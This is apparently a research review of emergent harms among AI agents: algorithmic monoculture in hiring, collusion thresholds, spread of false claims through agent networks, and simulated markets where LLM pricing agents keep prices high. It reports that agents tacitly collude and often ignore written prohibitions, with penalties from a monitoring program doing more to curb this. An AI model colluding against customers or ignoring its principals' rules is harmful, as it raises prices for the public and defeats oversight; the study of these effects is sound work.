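In their main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that a single vendor sells to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

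Sharing an algorithm disadvantages whichever firm hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, that firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own recruiter instead, it gets an independent ranking and can hire the recruiter's first choice unless the other firm has already hired that person. Under many plausible assumptions about ranking errors, the first choice from an independent ranking is better on average than the second choice from an equally accurate shared one.

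If your rival uses the algorithm, you do better with your recruiter when the algorithm is barely more accurate, and better with the algorithm when it is far more accurate. At some accuracy in between, you do equally well with either. But you would do better still with your recruiter if your rival used one too, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. So at that accuracy, both firms do better when both use recruiters than when both use the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than that, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, although both are still worse off than before the algorithm existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road lengthens everybody's journey.

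This is a clear example of emergent harm, because each firm chose the more accurate tool, the vendor sold a good product, and nothing malfunctioned. It is also hard to notice, since no single hire looks like a mistake.

The losses in their worked cases are small, however. In one case, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and would have got 0.552 with recruiters. The harm also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a widely used model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another case, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by getting an equally accurate one of its own. The paradox arises only while the algorithm's advantage is limited, because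 an almost perfect algorithm would send the two best candidates to the two firms, and no set of recruiters could beat that.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) limits how much total value firms can lose, for any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier paper is by Jon.) The price of anarchy is the best total value that the firms could achieve together, divided by the total in the worst situation where no firm would gain by switching alone. The paper proves that this ratio is at most 2, so the firms keep at least half of the best possible value.

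The proof starts from the best arrangement and looks at the people each firm would hire in it. In the actual market, firms with earlier turns would already have hired some of them. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the actual market achieves at least half of that total. If not, more than half of the value lies in people who are still available when the firm's turn comes. Each firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as hiring that person. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms together already earn at least that half.

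Kleinberg and colleagues call this result reassuring and write that monoculture is "not that bad". That is a fair description of typical cases, but the bound allows a large loss. To show that the bound cannot be improved, they construct a market with two valuable candidates among many worthless ones. One shared ranking always finds the best candidate but orders the rest at random, while another reliably puts both valuable candidates near the top. Every firm prefers the first ranking, and nearly half of the value goes unhired.

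The bound also requires each ranking to be at least as likely to order any two candidates correctly as incorrectly, a condition that a biased ranking breaks. If a ranking can be up to twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right, the guarantee weakens from a factor of 2 to a factor of 5. With no limit on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A regulator worried about hiring quality might therefore do more good by testing a dominant vendor's ranking for bias than by bringing in a competitor.

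Both papers count only the value of the people hired and leave out what happens to rejected applicants. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. About one good applicant in 3,000 is rejected by all five if the employers judge independently, compared with one in five if they share an algorithm. The employers may fill their posts equally well in both cases, so a calculation of their welfare would show no harm. Protecting applicants is a much stronger reason to require varied hiring methods than benefiting employers is.

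### When high prices can last

The two shops from the opening example cause harm by keeping prices high, which earns them more, rather than by making errors. The question is why neither undercuts the other.

The usual answer is that undercutting raises a seller's profit for one period but lowers it afterward. Let *C* be a seller's profit per period while everyone keeps the price high, *D* its profit in the period when it undercuts, and *B* its profit per period at the competitive benchmark. Let *w* be the weight the seller puts on a dollar of next period's profit compared with a dollar now. Assume that after any undercutting, everyone returns to the benchmark for good.

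A seller that keeps the price high earns *C* + *wC* + *w*²*C* and so on, which adds up to *C*/(1 − *w*). A seller that undercuts earns *D* once and *B* ever after, which adds up to *D* + *wB*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the price high is at least as good if:

*w* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *B*)

The top of the fraction is what the seller gains today by undercutting. The lower the threshold, the more easily high prices last. In the audit example, each shop earned $200 a day and could have earned $390 by undercutting. If competition would leave each shop with almost no earnings, the threshold is 190/390, or about 0.49.

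*Who Leads and Who Collects* gives figures for a simulated market with four sellers, whose products differ enough that some customers stay with a seller that charges more. Each seller earns 0.0815 per period at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.2011 at the monopoly price of 2.05. A seller that undercuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, so the threshold is (0.34 − 0.2011)/(0.34 − 0.0815), or about 0.54. The most profitable undercut is slightly smaller, to about 1.60. It earns 0.355 and raises the threshold to 0.56. With only two sellers in a similar market, the threshold would be about 0.39.

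More sellers raise the threshold because each has a smaller share to protect and more customers to win from rivals. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) show this in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, where the simplest case has identical products. If *n* sellers share a profit equally, each gets 1/*n* of it, and a seller that undercuts slightly gets all of it for one period and nothing afterwards. The threshold is then 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.50 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten.

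Poorer information raises the threshold because a seller may get away with undercutting. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* works this out for two sellers. If a rival notices undercutting only with probability *q*, the expected punishment shrinks in proportion and the condition becomes:

*w* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/[(*D* − *C*) + *q*(*C* − *B*)]

With the profits from the four-seller market, a detection probability of one half raises the threshold from 0.54 to 0.70, and a probability of one tenth raises it to 0.92. This version leaves out the difficulty real sellers have in telling why their sales fell. A seller who can't see rivals' prices doesn't know whether someone cheated or customers stayed at home. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that sellers must start a price war in either case, because otherwise a cheat could blame bad luck. Customers therefore sometimes get low prices even when nobody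 cheats.

The same report supports remedies that make sellers compete less often for larger stakes or make entry easier. When prices are fixed for several periods, a seller that undercuts its rivals gains for longer before they can respond. Two sellers of identical products whose prices stay fixed for *T* periods face a threshold of (1/2)^(1/*T*), which approaches 1 as *T* grows. The US government has used a similar idea when buying vaccines in bulk, which gives sellers more to gain from undercutting on each contract and delays the next chance to retaliate. Easy entry also helps because a seller has less to lose from a price war if newcomers would soon have pushed prices down anyway.

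However, these thresholds are low compared with how much ordinary businesses value future profit. A shop that borrows at 10% a year values a dollar tomorrow at about 99.97 cents today. By the formula for identical products, thousands of such shops could keep prices high together, and a regulator would have to freeze two shops' prices for more than seven years to stop them. Thousands of shops would be very unlikely to manage this. Ivaldi and colleagues say that the theory identifies which outcomes could last but does not predict which one will occur. They add that settling on a common price is probably harder with more sellers, but that economists have written little about this.

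The weight *w* can also be much lower than the interest rate suggests. A manager may expect to change jobs, the product may soon be obsolete, or an owner may have told the agent to focus mainly on this week. If the effective weight were 0.95 per day, a 14-day freeze would be enough to make undercutting worthwhile for two sellers. The theory therefore predicts the direction in which each remedy should work, but only evidence on real agents can show whether a feasible version is strong enough.

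It may also describe the wrong mechanism, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that high prices can arise without threats. Making punishment slower or less certain therefore might not lower prices.

### How a false claim spreads

Suppose that ten agents work on a project and one of them states a wrong delivery date. Agents that read its message may repeat the date, and agents that have repeated it may later check a document and drop it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in much the way that epidemiologists model a disease. In each round, an agent that holds the false claim has a probability *b* of passing it to each agent that reads its output. An agent that holds it has a probability *c* of correcting itself. As long as few agents hold the claim, it spreads if:

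*b* × λ > *c*

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. It is roughly the number of new listeners each step through the network brings. In a ring of ten agents who read both neighbours, λ is 2. If all ten read each other, λ is 9. In a star, where nine agents exchange messages only with a central one, a claim takes one step to reach the centre and a second to reach all nine outer agents. That is a ninefold increase over two steps, so λ is the square root of 9, or 3.

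With a transmission rate of 0.12 and a correction rate of 0.30, the products are 0.24 for the ring, 0.36 for the star and 1.08 for the fully connected group. Only the ring's product is below the correction rate, so the expected number of agents holding the claim falls by 6% a round in the ring. It initially grows by 6% a round in the star and by 78% in the fully connected group. The star has nine links and the ring has ten, so a regulator who judged safety by counting links would wrongly conclude that the star is safer.

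The condition also shows where a remedy would help most. If the central agent in the star raised its correction rate from 0.30 to 0.60, the claim would shrink by 6% a round instead of growing by 6%, even if the other nine agents did not change. In the fully connected group, checking after the fact could not stop the claim from growing, because a correction rate cannot exceed 1 and the product is 1.08. Someone would have to cut links or make the agents less credulous.

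To get this condition, Xie and colleagues simplify by tracking average probabilities, treating each message as an independent attempt to persuade, and keeping the rates constant. Independence is doubtful when all the agents run on the same model, because a claim that persuades one of them will probably persuade the rest. When they fitted the main version of their model to four network shapes, the correction rates were between zero and 0.025 and the transmission rates were at least 0.37. At these rates, which are less encouraging than those in the example, even a ring would spread the claim, and better checking would matter more than rewiring.

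The condition also misses some harms. In a one-way chain, like the eight websites that each rewrite the previous one's story, λ is zero because the chain has no loops. The formula therefore predicts no growth, but an error at the first website can still reach the last.

### When dense connections protect

Banks pass on losses, unlike people who repeat a wrong date, and this difference reverses part of the advice. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) studies banks that have borrowed from one another. When a bank cannot repay in full, its creditors share the shortfall, and any creditor whose spare money doesn't cover its share also fails.

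Suppose ten equal banks owe one another large debts, and each has 1 unit of spare money after paying its depositors and other senior creditors. One bank loses 7.5 units. Its spare unit covers part of the loss, leaving a shortfall of 6.5. If it owes money equally to the nine others, each loses about 0.72 and survives. If the banks instead form a ring in which each owes all its interbank debt to the next, the next bank bears the whole shortfall. That bank fails and passes on 5.5, and the losses continue around the ring until seven banks have failed.

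The critical size for a loss at one bank is the total spare money in the system, which is 10 units here. A fully connected network cannot absorb a larger loss, and every bank in it fails. Separate groups then do better, because the failed bank's senior creditors bear more of the loss and the other group is untouched.

| Debts among ten banks | Failures after a loss of 7.5 | Failures after a loss of 12 |
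|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes every other | 1 | 10 |
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 5 |

Economists call dense financial networks "robust yet fragile" for this reason. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) describes the phrase as a comparison of how the same network fares under different kinds of shock. A regulator therefore cannot choose the best network without estimating how large the shocks will be, and regulators have the least experience with the largest shocks.

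The ring stopped the false claim but did badly with both losses, because a loss is divided among those it reaches, while a claim is passed to each of them in full. A loss of 9 shared among nine creditors costs each of them 1, but a wrong date sent to nine agents is just as wrong for each. Both can occur among AI systems. A planted instruction is copied, whereas a failed provider's work is divided among the remaining providers when its customers move to them. In that second case, more providers with spare capacity would help until the load exceeded their combined capacity. Rules on interaction topology therefore need to start with what passes along the links.

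### Where the remedies conflict

Each model changes one quantity and keeps the others fixed, which a real government could not do. For example, the formula for correlated errors shows a gain from variety if every agent remains equally accurate. Suppose a rule makes some of ten deployers switch from the best model to weaker ones. The correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but the average variance of each agent's error rises from 1 to 1.5. The variance of the average error is then about 0.555, slightly worse than the 0.55 before the rule. A regulator would need to know how much accuracy would be lost by increasing variety.

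Adding sellers makes collusion harder but can make errors spread more easily. If four sellers' agents all read each other's prices, λ is 3, and if ten do, it is 9. An agent that misread its costs and posted an absurd price could then mislead more rivals. Hiding prices from rivals would reduce this risk and make undercutting harder to detect, but customers need to see prices to switch sellers, and a rival's agent can usually see any price that customers can.

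Cutting connections can also lower the correction rate, which the spread condition treats as fixed, because agents often discover mistakes by comparing their work. In the example, the ring was safe because its product of 0.24 was below the correction rate of 0.30. If agents with only two neighbours caught fewer errors and the rate fell to 0.20, the false claim would spread in the ring as well.

A trusted database that every agent consults would raise the correction rate without cutting any links, but it would also give all the agents the same source of error. If the database were wrong, *r* would be close to 1 for that fact, and the agents' agreement would look like confirmation. Shared errors are also a concern in the banking model, where the outcome depends roughly on the total loss. If five of the ten banks relied on the same faulty source and lost 2.5 units each, the fully connected network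 would collapse, although it could have absorbed a loss of 7.5 units at any one bank.

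## Experiments with different models and more sellers in simulated markets

The theory of tacit collusion predicts that high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers, but AI agents may not behave that way. Researchers have tested this in simulated markets, where they can add a seller or swap one model for another while keeping everything else the same. Increasing the number of sellers beyond three has lowered prices. Having sellers use different models has lowered prices in some combinations and left them at the monopoly level in others.

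### How a pricing experiment works

Most of these experiments borrow the market in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that identical learning algorithms can collude. Each seller has one product, which costs $1 to supply. In every round all sellers set their prices at the same moment, and a formula divides the customers among them. Seller *i*'s share is:

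*share*ᵢ = exp[(2 − *p*ᵢ)/0.25] / (1 + Σⱼ exp[(2 − *p*ⱼ)/0.25])

Here *p*ᵢ is the seller's own price, exp[*x*] means *e* to the power *x*, and the sum runs over all the sellers. The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. If two sellers both charge $1.80, each gets 41% of the customers and 18% buy nothing. If one seller then cuts its price to $1.60, its share rises to 61% and its profit per 100 customers rises from about $33 to $36. The competitive benchmark is $1.47, and a monopolist owning both products would charge $1.92.

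Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of scores. Each score, *Q*(*s*, *p*), estimates the long-run profit from charging price *p* when the last round's prices were *s*. After each round the agent updates one score:

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × [profit + *w* × best score next round]

α sets how fast the agent learns, and *w* is again the weight on next period's profit. With α = 0.15 and *w* = 0.95, if the old score is 4.00, the profit is 0.30 and the best score next round is 4.20, the new score is 4.04. Learning is very slow because scores move in small steps and the agent must try prices at random to fill in its table. The agents still ended up charging more than the benchmark without communicating. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues found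 much the same when they changed the number of sellers.

Such long training would be impractical for most businesses, so some economists doubted that the result mattered outside the laboratory. Fish and colleagues weakened that objection by giving the task to LLMs, which need no training on a particular market. In each round, a program sends each agent its earlier notes and a record of recent rounds, including every seller's price and the agent's own sales. The agent replies with a price and new notes, and the program calculates the sales and adds them to the record for the next round. The agent never sees the demand formula, so it has to learn from the results how customers respond. Prices also stayed high when the sellers used different pricing algorithms, an early sign that variety does not always break collusion.

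### Two sellers that differ

Jussi Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of difference between sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Most of their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents were instructed to give next round's profit a weight of 0.95. In theory, two such sellers can sustain the monopoly price once that weight reaches about 0.39. The researchers ran each set-up ten times, ending a run once all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

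| Two sellers | Final price | Above the competitive benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one seeking only immediate profit | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| LLM and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| LLM and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Large LLM and small LLM, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |

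A price 22% above the benchmark is most of the way to the monopoly price, which is 31% above it. Under the demand formula, two sellers charging $1.80 earn about nine-tenths of the extra profit that a monopolist would. When both agents sought only immediate profit, prices settled at the benchmark, so the instructions about patience worked as intended.

The drop from 22% to 7% shows how much access to a rival's prices can matter. In one run, the agent without its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The other agent first tried a higher price, got no response, and settled just below its rival at $1.55. This result gives weaker support to the limits on data sharing in the RealPage case than Keppo and colleagues claim, because they withheld a rival's past prices, which most shops display to everyone, whereas the RealPage settlement restricts private records. They also withheld the prices from only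 one of the two agents, so a rule that hid prices from every seller might work better or worse.

The Q-learning results suggest that two kinds of algorithm can fail to collude with each other even when each colludes with its own kind. The researchers first trained Q-learning agents against each other until their choices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, then paired one with an LLM. The Q-learning agent's prices kept jumping, and the LLM gave up its higher price. The figures of 2% and 8% make the effect look somewhat stronger than it was, because prices in these pairs never settled and the researchers reported the lower of the two final prices.

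Other mixtures of pricing methods can keep prices up. Bichler and colleagues paired an LLM agent that posted a price each round with one that chose probabilities for different prices. The second agent saw summaries of its own results but not its rival's prices. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second learned to charge a little less. Both prices could stay above cost, even though competition between identical products should bring them close to it.

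Pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one barely changed the price, though the pair took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. In the run described, the larger model held its price steady while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually began to follow. Both were small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so this was a weak test of mixing different models.

Keppo and colleagues then repeated some of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each set-up. Two patient agents settled at $2.31. As with the other model, differences between the sellers lowered prices, to $2.00 when their patience was unequal and $2.09 when their data was unequal. Both prices were still above the $1.92 that a monopolist would have charged.

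### A third, fourth and fifth seller

The same researchers also tested markets with three, four and five patient agents, and reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive benchmark, compared with 22% for two sellers. But they measured all of these against the two-seller benchmark of $1.47, and the benchmark falls as sellers join. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) gives a benchmark of $1.37 for three sellers in the same kind of market. For four sellers it is $1.33, and the demand formula gives about $1.31 for five.

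| Sellers | Final price | Benchmark for that number | Above the two-seller benchmark | Above its own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 3% | 15% |

The corrected figures are much less encouraging. Four sellers kept prices about as far above the competitive level as two did, and three sellers reached the monopoly price for their market, which is also $2.00. Five sellers still priced 15% above the competitive level, a figure based on the lowest of their final prices because their prices never settled. Customers paid about 16% less with five sellers than with two. But the competitive level itself fell by 11%, so most of the saving would have come from ordinary competition even if the agents had colluded as successfully as before.

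Nobody has explained the jump at three sellers. Agents in that market wrote that $2.00 matched their competitors' prices and avoided fluctuations, and a round number may have been easy to agree on without communicating. Markets took 195 rounds to settle with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. By the theory's thresholds, agents that gave the future a weight of 0.95 were patient enough to sustain monopoly prices in markets of any of these sizes. The extra sellers seem instead to have made it harder to reach a common price. The test for settling also became stricter as sellers were added, because every pair had to be within 5%, and five sellers form ten pairs.

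Other experiments also suggest that adding a few sellers may not be enough to prevent collusion. Lee and Park tested nine LLMs in markets of two and three sellers, and all three proprietary models remained collusive with three sellers. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) simulated a market where sellers choose how much to produce and total production determines the price. Five firms of unequal size, all run by GPT-4, kept the price 12–32% above the competitive level, although the researchers ran this market only three times.

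### Mixing models from four providers

A rule on model variety would probably concern which provider's model each seller uses. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee tested different combinations in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest available model from each of the Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek families. Lee turned the models' reasoning off or down to the minimum. Four markets used a single model for all sellers, six split the sellers evenly between two models, and one gave each seller a different model. Lee ran each of these 11 markets 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

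Lee measured collusion by profit in the last 50 rounds, on an index where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Markets using only Claude averaged 79%, those using only Gemini 72%, and those using only DeepSeek 24%. The GPT markets scored −15% because their prices were too high, not because the sellers competed fiercely. Prices averaged $2.62, well above the monopoly price of $2.05, so many customers bought nothing and the sellers lost profit too.

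Each mixed market can be compared with the average of the uniform markets for the models in it:

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average for uniform markets | Price | Average for uniform markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude | 92% | 76% | $2.08 | $2.10 |
| Gemini, DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | $1.82 | $1.90 |
| Claude, DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | $1.56 | $1.71 |
| Gemini, GPT | 35% | 29% | $2.06 | $2.46 |
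| Claude, GPT | −4% | 32% | $1.55 | $2.27 |
| GPT, DeepSeek | −11% | 4% | $1.55 | $2.07 |
| All four | 2% | 40% | $1.41 | $2.08 |

Mixing did not reliably reduce collusion. The mixed markets averaged 31% and the uniform ones 40%, a gap that chance could easily produce. All three pairings with Gemini scored higher than their uniform counterparts, and the other three pairings scored lower. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. Lee made seven such comparisons, which raises the odds that one looks significant by luck. Once corrected for this, the result narrowly passes one statistical test and fails another. But Lee collected the runs in two batches on different days, and the effect was almost identical in both.

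Mixing models looks better when measured by price than by the profit index, because prices were lower than the uniform average in all seven mixed markets. The two measures differ because the index also falls when sellers charge so much that they reduce their own profits. Four of the 20 Gemini markets got stuck at $3.00, which hurt sellers as well as customers. When Claude replaced half the Gemini sellers, profits rose because most of these mistakes disappeared, and the average price fell from $2.29 to $2.08. Customers therefore gained more from variety than the index suggests. However, the pairings with the largest price reductions included GPT, so mixing may mostly have corrected one model's malfunction.

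Gemini influenced final prices through its opening price. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models nearly stopped changing them, whatever level they had reached. Markets with Gemini sellers therefore tended to settle at higher prices. GPT sellers kept adjusting their prices, and only 11 of the 100 runs with them reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them.

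This differs from the process in the theory, where sellers keep prices high because they fear retaliation. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a seller, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested for retaliation directly by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's next moves with those in the original. Of nine LLM pricing agents that had instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues reported more consistent collusion with the same model, but in longer runs.

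Making price cuts harder to detect may therefore do little against such agents. A seller that keeps looking for profitable price cuts would do more. Deshpande and Jacobson tested something similar by replacing the two largest of their five firms with simple programs. Each program chose the output that would have been most profitable given the other firms' last decisions. The price fell almost to the competitive level, and the three remaining GPT-4 firms also moved towards competitive output. But the two replaced firms held 60% of the market, and the programs knew the true demand formula, which no real seller does.

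### Who earns the extra profit

When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. That six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek sellers 87% of the monopoly gain and the Gemini sellers only 59%. Across the pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. With all four models in one market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, but Gemini, which did the most to raise prices, again earned the least of the three that colluded.

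The smallest of Deshpande and Jacobson's five firms, with 5% of the market, benefited in a similar way. It produced more than its competitive output while the larger firms limited theirs, and its profit rose to more than double the competitive level.

This is awkward for any rule that depends on finding someone to blame. The seller with the largest profit had undercut the others, so a court that calculated damages from profits would punish the lowest price in the market most heavily and discourage the behaviour that customers need. If the court instead pursued the price leader, it would punish a seller that gained comparatively little and had only set a high starting price and stopped adjusting it. A structural remedy has an advantage here because a regulator does not have to choose between the two sellers.

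### Why the two main studies differ

Keppo and colleagues encourage regulators to promote "algorithmic diversity", while Lee concludes that variety alone does not reduce collusion. Their results conflict less than their conclusions because they mostly tested different kinds of variety. Keppo and colleagues mostly varied the agents' goals, the information they had, or whether they were LLMs. Lee gave every agent the same goal and information and varied only the model. In the one comparable test by Keppo and colleagues, using a large and a small model also left prices almost unchanged. In *Institutional AI (2026)*, pairs of sellers using models from different providers likewise colluded about as much as pairs using the same model.

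The studies' numbers are also hard to compare because their setups differ. Most of the comparisons by Keppo and colleagues involved two sellers, and all of Lee's involved four. Keppo and colleagues used a model built for long reasoning and showed it 100 past rounds, while Lee minimised reasoning and showed 20. Going by the final price, four identical DeepSeek sellers earned about 57% of the monopoly gain in the study by Keppo and colleagues, compared with 24% in Lee's. The difference could be due to the reasoning, the memory, the instructions or the versions of DeepSeek, because nobody has varied these one at a time.

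### What this means for a rule requiring different models

A regulator could fairly conclude that counting the models in a market is not enough. A rule requiring at least two models would permit the combination of Gemini and Claude, in which the sellers earned 92% of the monopoly gain. Sellers could also choose their models to profit from such a rule. A DeepSeek seller competing only with other DeepSeek sellers earned about a quarter of the gain, and would have earned more under a rule that made two of its three rivals switch to Gemini.

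Requiring a different model for every seller looks more promising. If four towns had four sellers each, with everyone in a town using the same model and each town using a different one, the average price in Lee's simulations would be $2.08. Rearranging the sellers so that each town had one of each model would lower it to $1.41, while every provider kept the same number of customers. But this is one combination of four models, and it included the GPT model that never settled. Lee did not test a market with only the other three, so the low price may be due more to GPT than to variety. There also might not be ten suitable models for a market with ten sellers.

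Such a rule would also be hard to keep up to date. Providers replace their models every few months, and a new version may open at a different price or stop adjusting at a different point. Sellers write their own instructions, which can matter as much as the model. The regulator would have to test combinations repeatedly, using realistic instructions, rather than relying on the provider's name.

The simulated markets leave out much that affects real prices. Costs never change, no new seller can enter, and customers respond to every price immediately. The starting prices are especially artificial. Lee allowed prices between $0 and $5, and Claude's opening price of $2.50 is the midpoint of that range. Tran and Yu found that making the currency unit ten times larger changed how collusive the prices looked in six of seven set-ups, though it should have had no effect. A real shop would start from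 the prices it already charges, so the high opening prices that shaped Lee's results might never occur. But if the shop's prices were already high, agents that soon stop adjusting could keep them there.

Neither study of mixed sellers used any provider's strongest model. Better reasoning could help an agent notice a profitable price cut sooner, or see sooner why its rivals would rather avoid a price war. Switching from DeepSeek's small model to GPT-5-mini raised the price that two patient sellers charged and lowered the price that two impatient ones did, so a regulator could not assume that stronger models would collude more.

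## Experiments comparing prohibitions, penalties and changed market rules

A government could also require owners to tell their agents not to collude, fine agents that do, or change how a marketplace sends customers to sellers, all without regulating the number of sellers or their choice of models. In simulations, telling agents not to collude has had little effect, and penalties have worked in some settings but failed in another. Steering customers towards cheaper sellers has helped the customers in some markets and hurt them in others.

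### Which tools need someone to blame

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the tools that governments use against human cartels into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design, and governance, which includes measures such as rotating the officials who oversee an industry. The paper contains no experiments, but it explains how each tool would carry over to AI agents. Most of the tools run into the problem of attributing an outcome to a particular party.

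Sanctions are weakened most when AI agents, rather than people, keep prices high. Investigators can trace a human cartel to particular managers, but they cannot easily tell which part of an agent's training led it to keep prices high. A developer could also escape the record of a punished "Model A" by releasing a slightly altered copy as "Model A.1". Leniency works because each conspirator fears that another will confess first, but an agent that drifted into high prices may have no conspiracy to confess. Monitoring can reveal a suspicious pattern without showing who caused it, and agents trained on the same data may move prices together without coordinating. Governance also needs a responsible party, which could be the company that built the model, the one that adapted it or the one that runs the marketplace.

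Idowu and colleagues give an example of market design from container shipping, where companies had publicly announced future price rises. In 2016 the European Commission had the companies stop publishing intentions that did not bind them, but did not fine them. A regulator could apply a similar rule to pricing agents without deciding which of them had colluded. The rule might still fail because agents can signal through the timing of their price changes. Limits on communication can also prevent useful cooperation.

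In 2023 Banerjee proposed a form of leniency that also works as a market rule. If one agent cuts its price and the others retaliate, the regulator compensates the first agent for lost revenue. In theory the regulator never pays, because every agent rushes to cut first and prices fall at once. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might instead take turns colluding and defecting to collect the compensation.

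### Telling agents not to collude

The easiest remedy would be to add a sentence or two to each agent's instructions. *Institutional AI* tested this in simulated markets with two firms and two products. One firm could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. As in Deshpande and Jacobson's simulation, the firms chose quantities rather than prices in each round.

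The firms could collude by dividing the market. With the demand figures from the 2024 experiment that this one follows, each competing firm would put about 64% of its output into the product that costs it less to make, and both products would sell for about $63. If each firm made only that product and acted as a monopolist, the price would rise to $70 and each firm's profit would rise from about $1,444 a round to $1,800.

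The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They graded each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms divided the market than competing firms would. Based on the figures above, a run could receive the highest grade, "severe", once a firm put about 84% of its output into one product.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Monitoring and penalties |
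|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Average grade, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Both firms use the same model | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Firms use different providers' models | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |
| Both firms use GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Both firms use Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The prohibition banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production, and warned that someone might be monitoring. Overall, it made no reliable difference to collusion. Grok-4 Fast colluded less with the prohibition, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more, possibly because the same text told each firm to maximise its own profit, so an agent could treat profitable specialisation as compliance. Agents that ignored the text faced no penalty.

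A warning did somewhat better in a pricing market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the two-seller experiment of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the instructions that had produced the higher prices in the original, sellers charged $1.73, 57% of the way from the competitive benchmark to the monopoly price. A warning about monitoring lowered the price to 24% of the way, but six of the seven runs still ended above the benchmark.

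### Making collusion costly

In the third condition of *Institutional AI*, a program checked both firms' output after every round for firms changing output together, output that stopped varying between firms, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. A firm that kept showing these patterns received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round. As a last resort, the program suspended it for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Firms could regain good standing by spreading their production, and were reminded of this every round.

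Penalties deter a firm that cares only about profit if:

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*

Here *p* is the probability of a penalty, *S* is its size and *G* is the gain from colluding. In the example, each firm gains about $356 a round by dividing the market, and the lowest fine would take $630 of its $1,800. The program would therefore have to fine a colluding firm in more than half of all rounds. With the highest fine, fining it in one round in five would be enough.

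Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, but the threat of enforcement alone was not enough. The program acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total.

The program enforced a rule about conduct, so this result should not count as a success for structural remedies. The only structural change the experiment tested was mixing models, which did not reduce collusion. If anything, the result supports repairing fault-based law instead, because the program needed no proof of intent or agreement. But the program had access to every firm's output at once, and it could take a firm's money without a hearing or an appeal.

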